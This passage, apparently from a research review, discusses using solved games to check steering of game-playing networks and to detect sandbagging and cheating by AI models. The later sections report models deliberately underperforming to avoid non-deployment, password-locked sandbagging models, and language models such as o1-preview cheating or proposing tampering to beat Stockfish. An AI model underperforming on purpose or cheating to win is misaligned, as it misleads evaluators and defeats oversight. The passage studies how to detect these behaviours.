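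That is plausible, especially for the last layer, which supplied more than half of the features tested. The network has to predict legal moves there, and Zhang's list includes the number and spread of legal moves but apparently not whether each move is legal. In the first five layers, a single tree reached 0.9 for 85% of the features. But a feature that no description fits might also have no simple meaning, and this test cannot distinguish the two cases.

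Zhang also argues that the unexplained features must reflect the network's own representations, because the network predicted legal moves almost as well with the autoencoder in place. This does not follow, since two autoencoders can preserve the predictions equally well and still divide the same information into different features, as the variation between random starts suggests.

A feature can match a human description without the network relying on it. To test whether the network did, Zhang switched features off during a game. The features came from transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate one of the network's processing steps. In one position, nine features in a late layer matched descriptions of an opponent's disc on a certain square. If the network relied on them, switching them off should have made it treat the disc as missing or as the player's own.

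The probability of a move that would be legal only in that altered position rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, while switching off an unrelated feature had no effect. So the network did use the nine features. But the combined probability of two moves that were legal only because of the opponent's disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, when it should have dropped to almost zero. The network apparently contained other information about the disc that the nine features did not capture. Zhang ran all such experiments on a single game, so it is unclear how common this is.

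## Checking whether steering did what was intended

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, without retraining. A change meant to make a chatbot more honest might only make it blunter, and it is hard to tell which happened. When a model plays a game, the rules can determine exactly what effect some changes should have.

The simplest method adds a vector to the activations:

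h → h + γw.

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a direction in the same space, and γ is the strength of the push. Researchers can take w from the weights of a linear probe or from a single learned feature. They can also subtract the average activations of one set of examples from those of another, or calculate which small change would make a behaviour more likely.

An experiment of this kind can meet three standards:

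- **Target:** the intended behaviour changed in the intended direction.
- **Side effects:** nothing else changed.
- **Soundness:** the model's moves are no worse by solved value than they were before.

### Changing one disc

Suppose Black has opened an Othello game at E3 and White is about to move. The Othello-GPT trained on random games represents the black disc on E4 as "yours", meaning it belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. A researcher adds the "mine" direction for E4. If the edit works, the network should predict moves as if that disc were white. In the diagram, B and W are discs and asterisks mark White's legal moves.

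```
   Real board          Edited board
    C D E F              C D E F
 2  . . . .           2  . . * .
 3  . * B *           3  . * B .
 4  . B B .           4  * B W .
 5  . W B *           5  . W B *
 6  . . . .           6  . . * .
```

The edit should add C4, E2 and E6 to the network's predicted moves, remove F3, and leave D3 and F5 unchanged. Black's first move always flips a disc, so this board never occurs in a real game and the network cannot have memorised the answer.

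To score the edit, the researcher takes the network's N highest-rated moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board (here five). The score is the number of illegal moves on that list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. A perfect edit scores 0. Without an edit, the network's top five would probably include D3, F3 and F5, giving a score between 2 and 6, depending on which squares came fourth and fifth.

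*Emergent World Representations* introduced such edits, using gradient descent to adjust the activations until a nonlinear probe reported the desired board. Later layers partly undid the change by drawing on information that the edit had not touched, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from a chosen starting point onwards. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition at every layer. These are the average errors over their 1,000 test cases:

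| Edit | No change to activations | Gradient descent, nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two lists of moves have the same length, so every illegal move included displaces a legal one and errors come in pairs. An average error of 0.10 therefore means that at least about 95% of the colour changes produced exactly the right set of moves. Nanda and colleagues also subtracted the direction for "flipped" from a disc that the latest move had just flipped. This reduced the average error only from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network probably uses other information about the disc.

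The error count is strict, but it would miss an accidental change to a distant disc that did not affect the next move. It also doesn't measure how the network divides probability among the moves. After random games, each of the five legal moves above should get 20%, but a network that gave one of them 96% and the others 1% each would still have an error count of 0.

### Several games in one network

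The board edits used a network that knew one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same design on random games from pairs of Othello variants, with 20 million games from each variant and no label saying which one was in progress. They used four games:

- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip has the same starting position and the same test for a legal move, but flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped row. If a move traps three discs, the middle one keeps its colour.
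- DelFlank starts from a spread-out position, allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
- Iago has the same rules as Classic, but with the names of the squares scrambled.

The rules provide the answer key throughout. They determine the legal moves and, because the training games are random, the exact probability that an ideal network would give each one. Chawla and colleagues scored predictions with

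1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U),

where P contains the ideal probabilities, Q contains the network's, and U gives every move the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect network scores 1, and one that knows nothing about the rules scores 0. Unlike the error count, this score penalises a network for dividing probability wrongly among legal moves. Every network scored above 0.98 on each game it had trained on.

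The researchers then trained separate probes for each game and used the probe from one game to edit boards in the other. They set γ to 5 and edited all eight layers. The error count was nearly as low as with the game's own probe. They take this as evidence that the two games share one representation of the board.

For Classic and NoMidFlip this is convincing. Their probe directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For Classic and DelFlank the similarity is only about 0.67. A vector at that angle still has a large component in the right direction, so a strong enough edit might change the disc. Chawla and colleagues compared these edits with no edit. Edits with random vectors of the same length, or with smaller values of γ, would show how precise the direction has to be. They acknowledge that they did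 not fully optimise the strength and that editing every layer may be excessive.

Iago tests whether the shared representation depends on the names of the squares. The probe directions for Classic and Iago are initially unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. A rotation, which changes directions but preserves lengths and angles, raises the similarity to 0.98. Part of that rise comes from the flexibility of the method, because there are only 192 probe directions in a space of 512 dimensions. The best rotation aligns even shuffled probes to 0.68.

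A steering test gives stronger evidence. Chawla and colleagues estimated a single rotation from the activations for matching Classic and Iago games. They then gave the network new Classic games, rotated its activations at one layer and checked whether it predicted the corresponding Iago moves. Its predictions were almost perfect when they rotated the activations at any of the first seven layers. Without the rotation the score was −2.9, far worse than uniform guessing. At the last layer the rotation worked well only at the start of a game, probably because no later layers could continue the calculation in the new notation.

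### Choosing which rules apply

Many sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The ideal prediction is then a mixture. If p is the probability that the game is Classic, and the next player has n₁ legal moves under Classic rules and n₂ under NoMidFlip rules, then

- a move legal in both games should get p/n₁ + (1 − p)/n₂
- a move legal only in Classic should get p/n₁.

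The value of p is also exact. The probability of a random game is the product of 1 divided by the number of legal moves at each turn, so a program can compare the two products. This gives researchers a correct answer for how confident a model should be about which situation it is in, which they usually don't have.

Probes could decode p from layer 5 onwards with about 90% accuracy. In earlier layers, they did no better than a probe given only the raw moves. Chawla and colleagues then switched off parts of the network one at a time and traced the choice of game to a short path. It starts in the feed-forward part of layer 4, which seems to detect the squares where the two boards differ, then passes through one attention head in layer 5 and that layer's feed-forward part.

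To test the path, they learned steering directions from one set of ambiguous openings and applied them to another. They measured Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games.

| Steering | Classic's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Whole path, towards Classic | 0.68 |
| Whole path, towards NoMidFlip | 0.01 |
| The next most influential head in layer 5 | about the same as with none |

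The comparison with another head is a good control because that head is in the same layer and had its own learned direction. However, steering affected the rules unevenly, since it could almost eliminate Classic but not NoMidFlip.

The share also leaves out moves that are legal in both games or in neither, so it cannot show whether steering made the network play moves that are illegal in both. This is worth checking because, in a related experiment, switching the path off reduced the probability on legal moves from 0.999 to 0.964. The probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from just 0.0001 to 0.0115, so most of the lost probability went to moves that neither game allows. Switching off a path is cruder than steering it, but the result suggests that the path does more than select the rules.

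Classic and DelFlank behave differently because their random games soon diverge. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal Classic games after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. On sequences that remain legal in both, probes in layer 5 decode the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%, so the network in effect represents these sequences as Classic games.

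Steering at layer 5 could not reverse this. Steering at layers 2 or 3 achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement in DelFlank predictions early in the game and about 30% by move 30. Steering at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board in layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, which is still poor. A researcher who tried only layer 5 would have concluded that steering could not change the choice between these games. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always with equal numbers of games from both variants, so the best layer might differ in other networks.

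### Caution and aggression in a chess engine

Steering a style of play is harder to check than editing a disc, because a request such as "play more aggressively" has no single correct result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tried steering style in the Leela Chess Zero network, run without the tree search.

They began by reading off the move the network would choose if each of its 15 layers were the last. In some puzzles, which they called forgotten puzzles, a middle layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Strict filtering left 8,648 of these, nearly half of which ended in checkmate.

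The network seems to have looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles, rather than finding the move by luck in some middle layer. The look-ahead also seems to have influenced the output, but something outweighed it. Earlier research had shown that this network represents later moves of a solution before choosing the first one, and Sandmann and colleagues repeated those tests on the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the solution's third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the one attention link that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in that head together.

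Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safety, which works well in most games. The search that produces Leela's training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when they ran it on these puzzles, so the training objective did not favour the quiet moves.

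They used steering to test this explanation. The older engine Stockfish 8 contains handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. If c(s) is the value of a concept in position s, s_m is the position after move m, and π(m) is the probability the network gives that move, then the network's preference for the concept is

Σ π(m) × [c(s_m) − c(s)], summed over all legal moves.

The steering vector is the average direction of change in the activations that would most increase this preference. Adding the vector multiplied by a negative γ reduces the preference. The researchers calculated the vectors on ordinary positions, chose γ from 12 values using half the puzzles, and measured the result on the other half. They averaged the results over 200 random splits.

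The best vector, applied at the second-last layer, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Across all 10,000 puzzles, steering at the best strength added 519 solutions and lost 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

Fifty random vectors, put through the same selection procedure, did much worse. This rules out two other explanations for the improvement: that any disturbance of this size disrupts the network's usual behavior, and that trying 12 strengths was enough to find an improvement by chance. But random vectors are a weak control, since a random direction probably has little to do with anything the network computes. Vectors for other chess concepts are a harder test of whether the safety concepts have a distinctive effect. Some of those also beat the random vectors, although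 the safety concepts had the largest and most consistent effects.

Steering with the same vector also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. If the vector only stopped the late layers from suppressing solutions, it should have had little effect on these puzzles. It probably makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, so steering could raise the puzzle score while making the network play ordinary games worse.

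The answer key also has limits, because parts of it are unproven. Lichess, which supplies the puzzles, relies on engine analysis to establish that one line is clearly best, and Stockfish's concept formulas are judgments. The mating puzzles are an exception, because a program can verify a short forced mate by trying every defence. Scoring the steered network on those puzzles alone would remove the dependence on engine evaluations.

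### Removing a pawn from the activations

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) examines another Leela network in a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. This is the best move under the rules of chess, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gave a pawn capture on g7.

The team had learned a set of features for the network, one of which responds to the player's own pawns. They subtracted that feature's contribution on g2, where White has a pawn. They also took the pawn off the real board and ran the unmodified network, which gives a direct comparison:

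| Move | Original position | Pawn feature removed on g2 | Pawn removed from the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Changing the activations had almost the same effect as changing the board. Comparing the two effects is an attractive way to check steering because it covers every move and doesn't require the game to be solved. It works whenever the researcher can also make the intended change to the input.

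The edit made the network choose better by hiding a pawn that was still on the board. A researcher who saw only the rise to 90.6% might think the edit had repaired the network's reasoning, when it had removed a distracting fact. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn feature made the network overvalue defence, and they offer further edits as support, but all of this evidence comes from one position.

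### Steering with rewards

A common recipe for a steering vector is to average the activations in examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average from examples of the opposite. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show that this can fail even in a tiny maze with two routes to the goal. Their network sees only the square it is on. At the fork, its activations are the same whichever route it is about to take, so

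h(upper route) − h(lower route) = 0.

The two sets of activations differ only after the choice, on squares that belong to one route or the other. The resulting vector encodes the network's position after the choice and has little effect on which way it turns.

Their alternative starts from the choice itself. For each recorded action a in situation o, they calculate the change in activations that would make the network more likely to repeat that action. They weight it by how much better than average the outcome was, and take the mean:

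w = average of (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | o).

G is the reward that followed the action, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction in activation space that most increases the action's probability. In the maze, the unsteered network took the upper route 43% of the time. It took that route 41% of the time with the subtraction method and 82% with the new method.

For chess, Poupart and colleagues used Maia-1500, a network trained to predict the moves of human players rated about 1500. They built a separate vector for each of three tactics: forks, in which one piece attacks two others; pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it; and skewers, in which the more valuable piece stands in front. They built each vector from 40 Lichess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the listed solution and 0 for anything else.

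On new puzzles, each vector alone raised the average log-probability of the solution by 0.403, which multiplies a typical probability by about 1.5. All three together raised it by 0.804, a factor of about 2.2. Retraining the corresponding layers gave similar gains but required storing 663,552 numbers instead of 1,152. The ranking of methods differed between versions of Maia trained on weaker and stronger players, so the vectors' main advantage is that they are small and easy to remove.

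Poupart and colleagues see it as a strength that the three vectors reinforce one another. In every combination they tried, each tactic gained at least about 1.5 times as much as from its own vector alone. But this also means that a vector built from pins makes the network better at forks, so the vectors are less specific than their names suggest.

The overall change in the network's move probabilities supports the same conclusion. The researchers scaled each vector to cause a divergence of 0.1 from the original network. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so three unrelated vectors should produce about 0.3 together, and three identical ones about 0.9. The measured divergence was 0.69, which roughly suggests that the three vectors share a large component, perhaps a general shift toward the forcing moves that solve puzzles.

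As with Leela, the puzzle solutions rest mostly on engine analysis. Poupart and colleagues say that the probability of a solution measures a preference for tactics, not playing strength. Maia was built to imitate fallible players, so a vector that makes it find more tactics may be restoring strong moves that this imitation suppressed.

### Reversed rules in vision-language models

The experiments so far used networks trained on games. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 general vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model was shown finished boards from small versions of tic-tac-toe, Reversi (essentially Othello), Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, a game in which players compete to claim squares on a grid. The prompt stated either the usual rule or its reverse, under which three in a row loses or the player with fewer pieces wins. The model had to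 name the winner or the loser.

The rules determine the correct answer, and guessing would be right half the time. On the same pictures, the models averaged 67.1% accuracy under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with invented words, accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%. The familiar meanings of those words apparently made the models more likely to apply the usual rules.

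Alam then tried to correct the errors by steering five open models. For each game, Alam trained simple classifiers on the activations to predict which rule the prompt stated and then which answer was right. For each new example, Alam moved the activations in one of the last 12 layers towards the average for examples with the same predicted rule and answer. Test boards never appeared in training. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model, accuracy rose most in Reversi and Dots and Boxes, while gains in Connect Four were limited. The improvements came mostly in the later layers.

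Another of Alam's tests suggests why. It asked directly about the board, for example who had four in a row or who had more pieces, without mentioning winning. These are the unsteered results for the same model:

| Game | Usual rule | Reversed rule | Direct question about the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 3×3 | 66.5% | 44.7% | 62% |
| Reversi, 5×5 | 61.3% | 41.5% | 77% |
| Connect Four, 4×4 | 58.9% | 48.2% | 56% |
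| Dots and Boxes, 6×6 | 65.8% | 32.6% | 86% |

In Dots and Boxes, the model usually identifies who has more boxes. Its score of 32.6% is well below chance, which means it often applies the usual rule when told to reverse it, so steering has a clear error to correct. In Connect Four, the model can barely identify who has four in a row, and changing the rule it applies cannot help much if it has misread the board.

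The successes may not mean that steering changed the rule the model applies, because the method includes a classifier that predicts the answer. If the classifier predicts "Black" and the edit moves the activations towards those of examples whose answer is "Black", the model may say "Black" without having applied any rule. Alam finds that steering works only when these predictions are accurate, which fits that explanation. The result shows that a classifier can often recover the right answer from late activations even when the model gives the wrong one. To show that steering changed the rule, a researcher could use a vector that depends only on the rule, then check that the answers reverse on every board.

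### Testing whether play stayed sound

| Experiment | Answer key | Target | Side effects | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board edits | Rules | Met in about 95% of edits or more | Met for the next legal moves | Does not apply |
| MetaOthello, edits across games | Rules | Met | Nearly as good as with the game's own probe | Does not apply |
| MetaOthello, choice of rules | Rules | Met towards NoMidFlip, partly towards Classic | Unclear for moves illegal in both games | Does not apply |
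| Leela, less concern about threats | Mostly engine analysis | Met | 129 puzzles lost, 519 gained | Not tested |
| Leela, pawn feature | Rules, one position | Met | Close match to the real board change | Met in that position |
| Maia, three tactics | Mostly engine analysis | Met | Vectors overlap | Not tested |
| Vision-language models | Rules | Mainly in two of four games | Unclear | Does not apply |

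Soundness does not apply to the Othello networks, which learned from random games and have no skill to lose, or to the vision-language models, which only judged finished boards. It matters a great deal for the chess networks. Haque and colleagues compared versions of Leela on endgame tablebases, and their method would work just as well for comparing one version with and without steering.

A network that gives a probability to every move also has an expected value loss in each position:

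L = Σ π(m) × ℓ(m), summed over all legal moves,

where ℓ(m) is the value loss of move m. In the earlier endgame with White's king on d5 and pawn on e4, only Kd6 wins and the other six moves draw, so L is the total probability on those six. If a vector meant to encourage pawn moves reduced the probability of Kd6 from 0.8 to 0.5, L would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The researcher would know the cost of the new style without asking an engine.

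Positions with several optimal moves let the researcher measure a change in style separately from a change in strength. In these positions, a vector for cautious play can shift probability from a sharp winning move to a quiet winning one without changing L.

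## Deliberately weak play and cheating

A strong player who keeps spoiling easy positions may be losing on purpose. A player who wins a position that legal moves cannot win must have benefited from something outside the rules. Exact answers can help expose both, but cheating is much easier to prove because the solved value of a position establishes what legal moves can achieve, but not what a player was trying to do.

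### Weak play by honest models

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. It matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming AI, describes an early demonstration. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

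When a model makes a move that throws away a win, it may be sandbagging or just playing badly, and the record rarely shows which. General language models can be very weak players. Kolasani and colleagues tested 44 models against an opponent that moves at random, and only one model won every game.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators can tell deliberate underperformance from inability. One team prepared five general language models and trained two of them to underperform unless a hidden password appeared in the prompt. The password let this team confirm that the models still had the ability. A second team had to identify the two sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had trained them. One task was to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against an optimal player, so the correct answers came from the game's full solution.

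| Model | Actual status | Tic-tac-toe score | Investigators' initial suspicion on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 59% (96% with the password) | 20% |
| Baobab | Honest | 28% | 80% |
| Maple | Honest | 5% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Honest, for reference | 97% | None |

The investigators got all three suspects wrong. The model Maple came from scored only 4% at tic-tac-toe before the first team changed it, so Maple's weakness at the game was real. The much smaller reference model happened to be good at the game, which made the larger honest models look as if they were playing badly on purpose. The first team chose the task partly for this reason.

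Technical problems can also look like sandbagging. Another honest model, Yew, was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. It scored 68%, compared with 97% for the original, probably because it often ran out of time, and the teams left that result out of the contest. The investigators also found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. But *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes this as a known behavior of language models that play games. In one set of failed trials at Chinese chess, rejected moves made up a third of all calls.

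The investigators eventually exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct example of each of several other tasks, after which its scores on them rose sharply. The method would not have worked for tic-tac-toe, where Taylor and colleagues later found that one example raised most models, honest or not, to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied in the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had seen. An optimal opponent that chooses at random between equally good moves would make copying less effective.

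### The below-chance test

Clinicians have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss or deafness. One solution is a forced-choice test, in which the patient picks one of two answers to each question and guesses when unsure. Someone who doesn't know the answers should be right about half the time, so someone who is right much less often probably knows them and is avoiding them.

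*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. The probability of guessing wrong ten times straight is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

The same reasoning works for chess endgames, where a tablebase shows which moves throw away a win. Suppose a model faces ten different winning positions, each with 20 legal moves, of which 2 throw away the win. A player moving at random makes such an error with probability 0.1 in each position. The probability of five or more errors is

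Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), summed from k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016.

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten positions contain the errors. A random player would make one error on average, so five errors would suggest that something is making the model more likely to choose the bad moves.

The test needs positions in which most moves are safe. In the earlier endgame with White's king on d5 and pawn on e4, six of the seven legal moves throw away the win. A player choosing moves at random would fail ten such positions in a row 21% of the time, so failing all ten would be little evidence that a model was playing badly on purpose.

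A low score can also have an innocent cause. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, notes that a score below the range expected from guessing may reflect a technical or procedural error. For example, if a chess program misreported which colour a model was playing, a competent model might look for moves that help its opponent. Varying the positions makes it less likely that one false belief about a particular ending explains every error, but would not fix a program that always reports the wrong colour.

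### The model's normal error rate

Random play is a poor baseline for a model that normally plays well. Suppose a model throws away the win in 2% of comparable positions under an ordinary prompt, but in three out of ten positions under a different prompt. A random player would make at least three errors 7% of the time, so the below-chance test would not flag the result. At its normal error rate, the model would make that many errors only about 0.09% of the time.

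Comparing a model with its own record also helps researchers avoid falsely accusing weak players. If a bad habit makes a model err in 30% of these positions, it will make five or more errors in ten positions about 15% of the time. A researcher who compared it with a random player would wrongly treat that result as remarkable.

However, a drop from a model's normal level shows only that something changed, and the new prompt might have confused the model. A score below chance is harder to explain by confusion. The normal error rate is also hard to measure if the model underperforms under every ordinary prompt, as Cedar did without its password.

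*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the below-chance test catches 40% to 60% of people who fake an impairment in laboratory studies and clears about 95% of honest examinees. Nearly half of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers so that their score looks like guessing.

Orthey and colleagues tried to detect people who fake an impairment by looking at the order of their right and wrong answers. They compared students pretending to be colour-blind with simulated guessers. People who try to look random tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a standard test, this separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.69, which is better than chance but too weak to show reliably that any one person is faking. These results don't establish whether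 language models also switch too often.

The way performance changes with difficulty may be a better clue to deliberately weak play. In earlier research that Orthey and colleagues describe, people faking a cognitive impairment did worse than chance on easy questions and moved towards chance as the questions got harder, whereas honest performance starts high and falls. In chess, a researcher could use the tablebase distance to checkmate as a rough measure of difficulty, and investigate a model that misses mates in one but finds mates in six.

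### When small models are told to underperform

The below-chance test assumes that a sandbagger finds the right answer and then avoids it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small general language models do this when a prompt tells them to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. The study used multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark rather than a game. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

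None of the three models scored significantly below chance in any of four subjects. These are the results for economics:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi. They could avoid right answers, as the last column shows, but only when the prompt spelled out how. Llama followed the instruction, but mostly by favouring certain letters. Across all subjects it chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

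The options were always in the same order, so the wrong answers at E and F might simply have been tempting. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options on each question. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after. With the options rotated, it got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

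The preference for certain positions is clear overall but does not determine each answer. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for concluding that it followed position.

These results weaken the below-chance test in two ways. A model can follow an instruction to sandbag and still score above chance, so a normal-looking score does not rule out sandbagging. A model can also score below chance without deliberately avoiding the right answers. If every correct answer had been at A, Llama's 4.3% would have looked like deliberate avoidance, even though its preference for other letters was enough to explain it.

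Games make this kind of bias easy to check. A researcher can shuffle the list of legal moves, if the prompt includes one, or reflect the board from left to right. Reflection never changes the solved value of a Connect Four position, and the same holds in chess when castling is no longer possible. A model that avoids winning moves should still avoid them after the reflection, while a model that favours one side of the board should stop avoiding them once they are on that side.

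The three models are small and old by current standards, and they were openly told to underperform. Cacioli notes that more capable models might sandbag by working out the right answer and avoiding it, in which case the below-chance test could work better.

### A network that imitates weak players

A model's activations might help show whether it is hiding an ability when its moves are not enough to tell. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network trained only on chess. Like Maia-1500, it imitates human players, including their mistakes, but it has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers could change the setting without changing the position or the network's weights.

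The dataset contains about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 chose a blunder at its lowest skill setting and the best move at some higher setting. The chess engine Stockfish was used to label the moves, and a move counted as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. These labels are engine evaluations, not solved values.

The researchers then tested whether Maia-2 fails to represent important facts at low rating settings, or represents them but doesn't use them. They used the rules to label 172 facts about each position, such as whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight is attacking two valuable pieces. Linear probes detected these facts with about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For a typical fact, accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points between rating settings. Probes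 trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% at the lowest.

So Maia-2 still encodes the threats that it fails to answer. Part of this stability probably comes from the model's design. The rating doesn't affect the first part of the network, which processes the board. It enters later, where it changes how the network combines the resulting features, and the later layers add to those features instead of replacing them. Testing probes on the layers before the rating enters would show how much of the 96% is already reached at that point.

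Stronger evidence came from changing how Maia-2 uses its activations. The researchers retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move, producing a separate version for each of 71 facts. They also trained a sparse autoencoder and steered the network by amplifying the features most closely associated with the relevant fact, with randomly chosen features as a control. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move on new positions.

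| Rating setting | No change | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Steering roughly tripled accuracy at the lowest settings. At the settings where Maia-2 had originally chosen wrong moves, steering reduced the share of blunders from 52.5% to 32.1%, while steering with random features reduced it to 47.3%. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that steering mostly affected how the network used the facts.

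Retraining the output layer helped much more. Even when the researchers trained it only on activations from the highest setting, it still reached 80.0% at the lowest setting. The low-rated activations must therefore contain the information needed for better moves, in a form that a weighted sum can use.

But 82.8% overstates how easily someone could recover a hidden ability without knowing which fact matters in a position. Each output layer specialised in one fact, and the researchers tested it on positions where they knew the best move responded to that fact. A layer trained on threats to a particular piece could learn to move or defend that piece. On positions involving other facts, the retrained layers usually did worse than the original one, so an investigator with an unfamiliar position would first have to work out which layer to use.

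Maia-2 plays badly at a low setting because its training rewarded accurate predictions of weak players' moves, not because it is sandbagging. Jiao and colleagues say that their results show neither deliberate concealment nor that language models use the same mechanism. Cedar is similar, since its makers trained it to copy a weaker model. Both networks can play better than they do, but that alone is not evidence of intent. A stronger case for intent would need to show that a model's play depends on its incentives, for example that it throws away wins only when told that winning would prevent its deployment.

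### Winning a lost position

A model cannot legally win from a position solved as lost if its opponent plays perfectly. If the final record shows that the model won, something broke the rules or the test malfunctioned. The researcher can conclude this without knowing how well the model plays. The same is true of drawn positions, including the starting position in tic-tac-toe, so nobody can legally beat a perfect player at that game.

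*Winning at All Cost* (2025) used this set-up with the general language models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Some of their responses proposed changing the game or interfering with the opponent instead of playing on. The models had no means of carrying out these proposals, and some examples came from prompts labelled "creative" or "evil", so the proposals show little about what the models would do unprompted. Models also often refused to move when told not to lose. One response justified this by claiming that every available move would eventually lose, which could be checked against a full solution of the game.

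The best-known experiment of this kind used chess. TIME reported in February 2025 that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had asked seven general language models to beat Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model.

| Model | Tried to cheat without hints | Succeeded without hints |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
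| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of trials | None |
| o1 and o3-mini | None | None |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost never | Not reported |

The prompt made a large difference. Klein reports in the Chess.com article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated more than two-thirds of the time after the researchers told them how strong the engine was.

The percentages are approximate. The researchers noted that companies change their models without announcing it. Early tests of o1-preview showed higher rates, but the researchers left those tests out after the rate fell. Heavy demand for R1 also limited how long it could reason, so its measured success rate may be too low. All seven models are now old, and these rates may not hold for their successors.

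Vague instructions may explain some of the behaviour. David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that people who want an AI to follow rules have to state them. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a measure of dishonesty. But in one trial, o1-preview wrote that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The model had therefore distinguished winning from fair play and disregarded the difference, which is more worrying than misunderstanding what chess involves.

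Chess has not been solved from the starting position, so a win against Stockfish would be extremely suspicious but not proof of cheating. A researcher could instead start the model in an endgame that the tablebases list as lost and use them to choose the opponent's moves, so that the model could win only by cheating. Starting other games from a winning position would show whether the model still cheats when it could win fairly.

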